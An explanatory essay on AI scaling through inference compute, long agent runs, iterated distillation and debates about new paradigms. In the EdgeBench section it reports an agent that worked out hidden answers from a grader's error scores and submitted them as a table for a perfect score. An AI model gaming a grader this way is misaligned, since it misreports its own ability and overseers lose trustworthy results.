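The training budget limits 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The inference budget C limits 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts, so a model can make k = C/(2N) attempts. A larger model improves the A term but allows fewer attempts, which makes the G term worse. Chinchilla recommends larger models because it has no G term.

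The team tested 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. One was LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When every model had the same training and inference budgets, the best one on LAMBADA had only 37 million parameters. The budgets imply that it was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter, and could make 27 attempts. It scored 49.9%. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and scored 27.3%.

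Small, heavily trained models performed best on all eight tasks. They also performed best on the three tasks for which the team fine-tuned the models, although the best amount of training text was somewhat lower. The formula, when fitted only to models trained in the usual range, predicted the results of the heavily trained ones with an error of 2.8%.

This is good evidence that planned inference should change how developers train a model, but it assumes a perfect checker, because any correct attempt counts as a success. Someone with 27 answers from a weak model and no way to test them might well prefer one answer from a larger model. Shen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the amount of training text in their chess study. When they divided a training budget between pretraining and RL, the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla figure. However, they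 scored single attempts and left inference compute out of the budget, so small models gained no advantage from needing less compute to run.

### Long runs and learning within a task

An agent can use inference-time compute differently, because it gets feedback on its work and can build on earlier results for hours. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measured how much this helps on 134 tasks in science and machine learning, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each task took human experts 57 hours on average. Agents had at least 12 hours per task, and in that time they could test their work and submit it to a hidden judge that returned scores or other feedback.

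The group ran five models three times on each task: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Progress on single tasks was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one 12-hour run, an agent reconstructing the first detection of gravitational waves made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score noticeably. But when the group averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks, the result was a smooth curve:

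S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of S_max, and β sets the steepness. This is the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL training, with the starting score set to zero and hours of work in place of RL compute.

*EdgeBench* offers an explanation for the shape. Each partial success makes others easier. For example, once a program runs, it becomes possible to find the remaining bugs. Let x be the share of the attainable score the agent has reached. If progress per unit of log time is proportional to x(1 − x), it is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to gain. Solving for x gives the curve. The explanation requires tasks to have roughly similar midpoints and speeds, and it can fail when progress depends on getting past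 a single bottleneck.

The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over 12 hours. A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about one point. The same kind of curve also fitted well in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models and 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models.

That precision is unsurprising, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging many tasks smooths out the jumps, so most S-curves would fit well. Three alternatives had typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the chosen curve, and curves that fit equally well can have different ceilings. The study also plots scores against elapsed time rather than compute. A model that writes faster uses more tokens in an hour, so the study can't measure the rate of return on compute.

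A straight line in log time fitted the scores clearly worse than any of the S-curves, which suggests that each doubling of the time eventually adds less than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. It scored almost as much in two hours as GPT-5.4, released 12 weeks earlier, did in twelve (39.3). Switching to the newer model therefore helped about as much as working six times longer, although service interruptions may have lowered GPT-5.4's score.

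The group also tested whether agents were learning from feedback or just getting more chances to be lucky. On 17 tasks, it compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate runs. This is the study's strongest evidence for the lasting view, because it shows that agents can achieve more by working continuously than by making repeated attempts in the same total time. The agent keeps what it learns in its files and its context (the text it can read at once), while the model itself does not change.

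Newer models also learn faster within a task. The group chose 18 tasks on which models made similarly weak first attempts, then measured how much they improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. The group describes the trend as a doubling roughly every three months. The trend reflects better models rather than more inference, and it can't continue for long on these tasks because scores stop at 100.

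Developers may find further ways to use inference. Epoch AI's essay predicts that they will train models to work in teams, which would let them add agents to a job much as a company adds staff. Longer runs and larger teams cost more, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that larger tasks justify larger budgets and that prices keep falling.

More time also gives an agent more chances to exploit a flawed scoring system. While the group was developing the tasks, one agent made over 400 submissions to a fluid dynamics problem. It worked out the hidden answers from the error scores and submitted them as a table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The group revised or removed the tasks where it found this behaviour, and limited submissions and feedback, but it does not claim to have closed every loophole.

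### Turning expensive answers into training data

Iterated distillation uses long reasoning during training so that the model doesn't need it on every task. The developer gives a model a lot of inference-time compute, so that it produces better answers than it could give immediately. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra compute, which is called distillation. The new model can do better still with extra inference-time compute, and the developer repeats the process.

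Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, as the model case. It started with a randomly initialised neural network that took in a board position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search ran the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue, which produced better moves than the network alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. The improved network then guided the search in the next batch of games.

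Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds of distillation. By then its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

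Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength. Distillation had therefore turned a great deal of search into skill that took almost no compute to use. But even after more than a thousand rounds, search at inference time still added more than 2,100 points, a gap at which the weaker player practically never wins.

The process may also ease the shortage of training signal that Ord finds in RL. AlphaGo Zero's search compared alternative moves, which gave its network a target for every move. Training on good worked answers similarly gives a language model a target for every token, although a checker is still needed to identify the good answers.

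For language models, maths and code are the obvious place to begin. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer trains the next model on the ones that pass. Epoch AI's essay suggests that xAI did something like this for Grok 3, whose non-reasoning version was good at AIME problems. That would be only one round, and the hard part is to keep improving over many. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory had visibly managed this with language models. He warned that progress might stop early, each round might need a larger model, or the rounds might take too long.

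Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in public data. Developers have been training smaller models on more text than Chinchilla recommends, and these models have become much cheaper to run, so generating training data now costs less. But developers would make the same choices just to serve users cheaply, and the data cannot show whether anyone is running the loop.

Go differs from most other work mainly in that its rules determine who won, without effort or error. Ord suggests that a developer could handle essays by generating many, editing them heavily, and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and accuracy. A model would have to do most of that scoring, and any mistake it made consistently would go into the training data for the next round. The table of stolen answers in *EdgeBench* had a perfect score, so a developer who selected training data by score would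 have kept it. Ord accepts that the process might produce superhuman ability only in areas such as maths and coding.

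## Arguments for and against a new paradigm displacing the current one

Iterated distillation improves AI only when a developer trains another model. Between training runs, a model's parameters stay fixed, no matter how long an agent works or what it discovers. Several prominent researchers think that this limitation, or a deeper flaw, will prevent today's systems from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They expect a new paradigm, a different general recipe for building AI, to replace the current one. Others reply that developers can add what is missing to the current recipe, or that a new one would arrive soon enough to make little difference to forecasts.

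### What the critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever thinks the main fault of current models is poor generalisation. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research with much bigger computers. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make models better without transforming them. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and probably has the better career. He considers models a more extreme case of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and on variations they generate.

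Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. But people also learn maths and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than AI models do. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't judge them.

If the weakness comes from how a model learned, longer thinking won't remove it. Sutskever describes a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. More turns may only prolong the cycle. He offers no test of his claim, but a fair test would give a model about as much practice in an unfamiliar field as a person gets, with no purpose-built training tasks, and check whether it becomes as reliable as the person. If further scaling alone produced such a model, he would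 be wrong. Rising benchmark scores would not prove him wrong, because he later clarified that current methods will keep delivering improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI, once expected scaled-up RL to lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he now thinks AGI also needs multimodal perception and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment). He worries most about how models handle failure. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails, and that he wouldn't call a system AGI until it can get itself unstuck. He left OpenAI to work on this.

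More attempts help little if each one starts from the same mistaken beliefs. Within one long run, however, an agent in *EdgeBench* did learn from feedback while it still had its notes. To refute Tworek, agents would have to recover reliably from problems that had defeated them, then apply what they learned to later jobs. His change of mind matters because he helped build the method he now finds insufficient, but it moved his forecast for AGI only slightly.

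Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more radical objection, which implies that extra inference-time compute is mostly wasted because the model has no accurate picture of the world to search through. A system with a good world model can predict how a situation will change after an action, so it can try out plans internally before it acts. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that this kind of search is what reasoning is, and that chain of thought is "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing a text predictor towards it. He left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI Labs to build world models.

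He doubts that text could ever supply one. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends the brain signals along roughly a million nerve fibres, at about one byte per second per fibre. The total is more than 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But the comparison counts raw bytes, and most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. Children born blind also learn to reason and plan. The calculation shows that video is a huge source of data, but not that intelligence requires it.

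LeCun's design, JEPA, learns an abstract summary of a scene and predicts how the summary will change. It leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as which way a balanced pen will fall. He says he spent about ten years failing to get useful results by predicting every pixel. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he reports that AMI Labs' models can already flag physically impossible events in videos, which is still far from planning a day's work in a factory.

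LeCun accepts that language models work in maths and coding, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols, so progress in those fields can't refute him. He would be wrong if a language model reliably planned everyday physical tasks it had not trained on, since he says such models will never do this. His claim to Gamble that language models cannot search for an answer already looks too strong, because systems built on them do search, even if a program outside the model directs it. An agent can also find out what an action does by taking it and reading the result. This is easy in software but can be disastrous in a chemical plant, so LeCun's argument is strongest for physical work. Physical work is also AMI Labs' market, and Gamble's firm has invested in the company.

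### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

LeCun also criticizes how models learn, whether from text or video. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". Human experts do the learning for them by collecting data, designing rewards and deciding the order of the training stages. A larger training set doesn't solve this, because the world keeps changing and producing cases that no dataset contains. They propose a system that learns both by watching and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two. They acknowledge that nobody yet has an effective way to build one at scale.

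Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Sutton's argument that language models can't learn on the job at any scale, so continual learning needs a new architecture, which would make a separate training phase unnecessary. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student add that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximate picture of it. A frozen model still reasons from an old picture, even if it thinks for longer. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which puts them at odds with supporters of iterated distillation.

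In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) explains why he thinks a language model can't pick up continual learning from the human writing it imitates. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning over a million steps, changing its parameters as it goes. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained on the whole process to predict the program's next move. The developer then freezes the transformer's parameters and lets it play.

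To imitate the program properly, the transformer would have to keep getting better at Breakout as the program did. The program improved by changing its parameters, but the transformer's parameters are fixed, so it has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning algorithm and run it, but training a real transformer only finds the fixed network that comes closest to the program's moves. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. It can't imitate the learning in between, or not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a new field.

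Byrnes writes in a footnote that 10,000 passes through the network, with chain of thought, would not change the argument. His reason, given in the discussion below the post, is that the model reads its notes with the same fixed parameters on every pass and has a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. If the model can't follow the textbook, he argues, it won't be able to follow its own notes on the textbook either.

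This suggests an experiment that Byrnes says nobody has done. A developer would remove everything related to linear algebra from the training data, train a language model on the rest, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books.

One commenter replied that each token the model writes carries the results of its last layers back to the first layer on the next pass. The model could therefore explain a new concept to itself in terms it already understands, and its stored activations for that explanation would serve in place of updated parameters. RL could train it to write such explanations. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that the process might be extremely inefficient, but thought that automating AI research may need much less new understanding than linear algebra did.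 *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another online essay, goes further and argues with fair confidence that context and saved memories can replace parameter updates for most practical purposes.

Byrnes accepts that a model with a long enough context could in principle carry out any computation, so he has not shown that chain of thought can never support deep learning of a new subject. The disagreement is about how much compute this would take. Byrnes would be right in practice if learning linear algebra from a book took more inference-time compute than retraining the model, but nobody has measured this.

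Byrnes also says his argument about imitation doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence. A developer could write code that collects a model's experience and keeps updating its parameters, and Byrnes would credit any resulting continual learning to that code rather than to imitation. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that nobody can turn the later stages of language-model training into real continual learning, but his argument doesn't establish that. Researchers are already trying several ways to do it.

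### Whether research effort is too concentrated

If these critics are right, the field may be slow to find out, because it puts so much effort into tasks with checkable answers. Sutskever told Patel that companies have teams producing RL environments, which are practice tasks with a built-in reward. He thinks these teams often take their ideas from the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. Scores then go up whether or not the model has become better at learning.

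Laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use web browsers or Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argues that this spending makes sense only if the laboratories expect models to stay bad at learning on the job. But the spending may be worthwhile even if they don't, because a company can sell a model that is good at Excel this year while expecting a much better learner to replace it in three years.

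A new approach also starts at a disadvantage because its early versions will lose to mature language models on most existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not apply at all to a world model of a turbojet engine. LeCun said at Brown University (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, which he thinks won't happen. According to a summary from NYU (2026), he had warned in January that the industry's heavy emphasis on these models could stall development of truly intelligent systems.

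Even so, his own company has raised over $1 billion, and Sutskever's has raised more. Gamble lists World Labs, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Tesla among the others building some kind of world model. The start-ups have raised little compared with the sums behind language models, but past breakthroughs did not need much money. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he says equal about two of today's.

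Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI has raised in total. Sutskever replied that the large laboratories split their research compute among many projects, and that showing that a new idea works doesn't require the largest scale.

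A shortage of chips probably isn't stopping anyone from trying a new idea, but is more likely to matter later, when an idea has worked on a few chips and someone has to commit thousands to find out whether it still works. A leading laboratory has little reason to take that risk while its current approach still produces gains. More funding for alternatives might not help much if Sutskever is right that the field has more companies than ideas.

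### How long a new paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander replies to people who think AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't reach AGI, and asks how long the next big idea would take. He lists the main steps so far: the first neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and inference scaling in 2024. Critics such as LeCun usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, so Alexander estimates the wait for another idea as big as the transformer.

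He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If T years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

P(wait > t) = T / (T + t).

This formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last idea and the next. If the wait from today until the next idea is W, the share of the gap that has already passed is T/(T + W), which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. W is longer than t exactly when this share is below T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

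The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable idea within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander notes that optimists about language models expect AGI to take about three to five years anyway. But the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years.

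The table applies the formula to other dates on his list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference scaling (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
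| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer ranges from months to decades depending on how big the missing idea is, and people disagree about its size. The top row applies if AGI needs one more step like reasoning models, while one of the bottom two might apply if it needs a whole new way for networks to learn.

Past gaps can't show whether the rule works, because the median forecast is too short during the first half of any gap and long enough during the second half. The forecast therefore succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the length of the gap. The same would be true for other events, such as earthquakes, because the rule uses no information about AI except one date.

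The estimate is also for any idea as important as the transformer, which might not be the one the critics want. If AGI needs two such ideas, the wait will probably be longer. A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which laboratories now have the chips to do quickly. His argument is strong for a method that can use the same chips and data, but weaker for LeCun's approach, which needs huge amounts of video and sensor data, or for Sutton and Javed's, which aims for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts.

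Alexander argues that even if the easy ideas have already been found, fields usually attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances about the same length. AI has grown unusually fast, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. But this assumes that the new researchers are looking for new paradigms. If most of them are improving language models, the search for a replacement may have grown much less than the field.

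### Whether a new paradigm would carry on the trend

Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on when a new paradigm arrives. He says new paradigms have let progress continue when scaling the old ones became inefficient. Language models still turn scale into results efficiently, so the leading laboratories don't need an alternative and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at about the same rate. If he is right, extrapolating from language models could give good forecasts even if those models never become AGI. Today's concentration of effort on them would also do little harm, because researchers will switch to other approaches when the returns fall.

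The rise of reasoning models fits this account. If Ord is right that pretraining had stalled, RL and longer answers kept progress going with hardly a pause. But that change was easy because developers kept the transformer, the pretrained models and most of their chips. Alexander's list also contains a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning. Sutskever recalls that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they worked, which helps to explain the gap. Compute is now plentiful, which favours Alexander's view. But his view also depends on a stock of good proposals waiting to be scaled up, and Sutskever thinks the field has run short of ideas.

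A bigger problem is that Alexander's mechanism needs a visible slowdown to trigger it, and Sutskever doesn't expect one. If benchmark scores keep rising while models remain poor learners, laboratories could stay with the current recipe for years and never search seriously for what it lacks. Alexander would be wrong, however, if gains did stop and several years of trying alternatives failed to restore them.

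Some of Alexander's critics can accept most of his conclusion about timing and still believe that letting models think longer won't be enough. Patel thinks current models lack important abilities but still expects AGI in the next decade or two, and Tworek has barely changed his forecast.

### Adding to the recipe or replacing it

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new paradigm. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues that AGI rests on transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning. He thinks these will shape the next decade and more. His view leaves room for a great deal of new research, as long as it builds on those three.

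Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, take a more cautious view. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports fairly broad agreement that the current recipe isn't enough for human-level AGI, even with inference scaling and tools. But it counts continual learning, much longer memory and better decision-making as "evolutions" of that recipe, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training methods. By this definition, Tworek is mainly asking for an evolution. LeCun's proposal is harder to place, since the paper lists explicit world models as a possible shift but also discusses learned world models as part of current research.

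The DeepMind team, like Alexander, expects a paradigm shift to come after improvements to the current recipe reach their limit. The team does not give odds on the timing, though Alexander does, and it calls predicting such shifts and their effects "near impossible".

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to think the current recipe could go far. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward over time. No agent can do better on average across all computable environments when simpler environments are weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, but most of what it does is prediction, and pretraining a large model on broad data can be seen as a rough approximation of that part. Inference-time search could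 then supply the planning. Genewein and colleagues call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. It also leaves open how much compute the recipe would need, and crude versions of AIXI need very rapid growth in compute for steady gains in intelligence.

They also list problems that come from training on data collected in advance, and so might force a replacement. For example, training text doesn't show how uncertain each statement is, which may be one reason models make things up. A model that learns to act from records of other people's actions may also mistake what caused what. Newer models have improved on these problems without a change of paradigm, but the team can't tell whether that will continue.

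The paper's "abstraction barrier" is similar to Byrnes's worry. Co-author Alexander Lerchner proposes that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. The paper describes a modern model trained on as much text as today's but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge, and calls it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity. This test is much harder than Byrnes's, which supplies the textbooks. Humanity needed more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics to get from Newton to Einstein, so a model could fail the test and still be as inventive as any person. If the barrier is real, new concepts would also need to be checked against the physical world, which could slow AI progress to the pace of laboratory science. Lerchner and his colleagues think large groups of AI systems might still achieve far more than any one of them.

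The paper considers whether good ideas are getting harder to find. It cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but argues that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it keeps growing tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

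## How much of the progress since 2024 came from longer thinking

Users pay more for longer answers on every task, so whether the gains since 2024 can continue depends a good deal on how much of the improvement came from longer answers rather than better training.

Models began to improve faster at about the time developers scaled up inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also used more RL and taught models to write out their reasoning within the same few months. The timing alone therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

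### Two versions of Claude Sonnet

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the effects for one early reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he compared the two using Epoch AI's benchmark results.

Epoch AI had run Sonnet 3.7 with several limits on the length of its reasoning. On each benchmark, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord used this trend to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers as long as Sonnet 3.6's. He credits the difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score to RL. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

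| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, Sonnet 3.7's longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers.

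The guess about the base model is a minor weakness. If Anthropic also improved that model before the RL training, the improvement is part of the gain at equal length, so RL accounts for even less of the progress. The straight-line fit is a bigger problem, especially on Mock AIME, because the true curve has to bend near 0% and 100%. Ord tried S-curves instead and still found that longer answers accounted for much more of the gain than RL did.

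It is harder to decide how to credit a gain that needed both changes. Sonnet 3.6 had no training in long reasoning, so it might have wasted most of the extra tokens. If S(model, length) is the score, Ord splits the gain like this:

total gain = [S(3.7, short) − S(3.6, short)] + [S(3.7, long) − S(3.7, short)]

The first bracket is the effect of training and the second is the effect of length. But one could equally lengthen the old model's answers first and then switch to the new model:

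total gain = [S(3.6, long) − S(3.6, short)] + [S(3.7, long) − S(3.6, long)]

Suppose, hypothetically, that Sonnet 3.6 would have gained 8 points on MATH level 5 by using thirty times the tokens to make repeated attempts and vote on the answer. Longer thinking would then account for 8 of the 34 points, or 24%, and training for the other 26. Ord's 82% is best understood as the share of the improvement that users have to pay for on each query, not the share they would have got without RL. Ord says that RL taught the model to use long reasoning productively.

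### The gain in terms of pretraining compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already used a different measure, estimating how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match a reasoning model. For OpenAI's GPT models, they fitted an S-curve to benchmark scores against pretraining compute, then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, matching o1 would have taken about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model. OpenAI most likely increased training compute by less than 20% to make o1.

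For Sonnet 3.7, their central estimate was a tenfold gain, roughly, within a range of 1 to 100 times. They also compared the model with and without extended reasoning, and concluded that training and longer thinking had contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

Ord gives training a smaller share than Ho and Berg do, partly because Sonnet 3.7's answers are two to three times as long as its predecessor's even with extended reasoning switched off, by Epoch AI's count. Ho and Berg attribute the whole gain in that mode to training, although they acknowledge the problem, while Ord compares the models at equal length. One analysis also splits the gain in points and the other in compute. These splits need not match, because a large increase in compute adds only a few points near the top or bottom of an S-curve.

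Ho and Berg's estimates depend more on guesses about base models than Ord's do. For instance, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case some of o3's apparent gain from reasoning came from better pretraining. Ho and Berg also left out other improvements in training methods, so their estimates could be too low. They consider the numbers highly uncertain, but still fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

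The improvement varied widely by benchmark. Reasoning models did essentially no better than their counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, but scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. They did far better than other models on Mock AIME, but only slightly better on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers, and have also put more effort into those tasks.

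Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Many popular benchmarks have answers that a machine can check, so an average over them probably overstates how much reasoning has improved other kinds of work.

### Higher scores at the same pretraining loss

Both estimates relied on guesses about training details that the companies kept secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released data that make some of those guesses more plausible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He thinks AI's many methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress at prediction should therefore be central to understanding progress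 in AI.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The developer repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

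loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and a token it gives a 50% chance adds 0.69. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity in its chart.

Developers measure this loss at the end of pretraining, so neither RL nor longer answers can change it. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining.

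Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published Anthropic's loss curve and weighed the use of loss as a shared measure of progress. He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Two reports of his post, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give these figures:

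| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible improvement in prediction, and o3 scored 22 points higher with almost none. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, gained 10 points from better pretraining. Even small differences in loss matter. Reducing the loss from 0.904 to 0.876 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40.5% to 41.6%.

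The matching losses also make Ho and Berg's guess more plausible, since we would expect them if OpenAI had made o1 and o3 from GPT-4o. They don't prove it, because two separately trained models can happen to predict equally well. Anthropic's data similarly support Ord's guess. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of RL training from that of longer thinking, because OpenAI gave o1 much more RL than GPT-4o and also let it write much longer answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, which is reasonable if making long answers useful counts as an effect of RL. Under Ord's accounting, most of the same gap could count as an effect of inference.

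Some evidence suggests that longer thinking does not explain all of the progress. Sonnet 3.6 gained 3 points over the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about the same loss, and neither model had an extended reasoning mode, so other changes after pretraining must have helped. o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, could match o1's results with roughly a third of the tokens, so at least part of its 6.5-point lead would probably remain if both models used the same number of tokens.

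OpenAI's data fit Ord's belief that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning. But Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, so pretraining had not stalled at every leading developer.

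### OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining since February 2026

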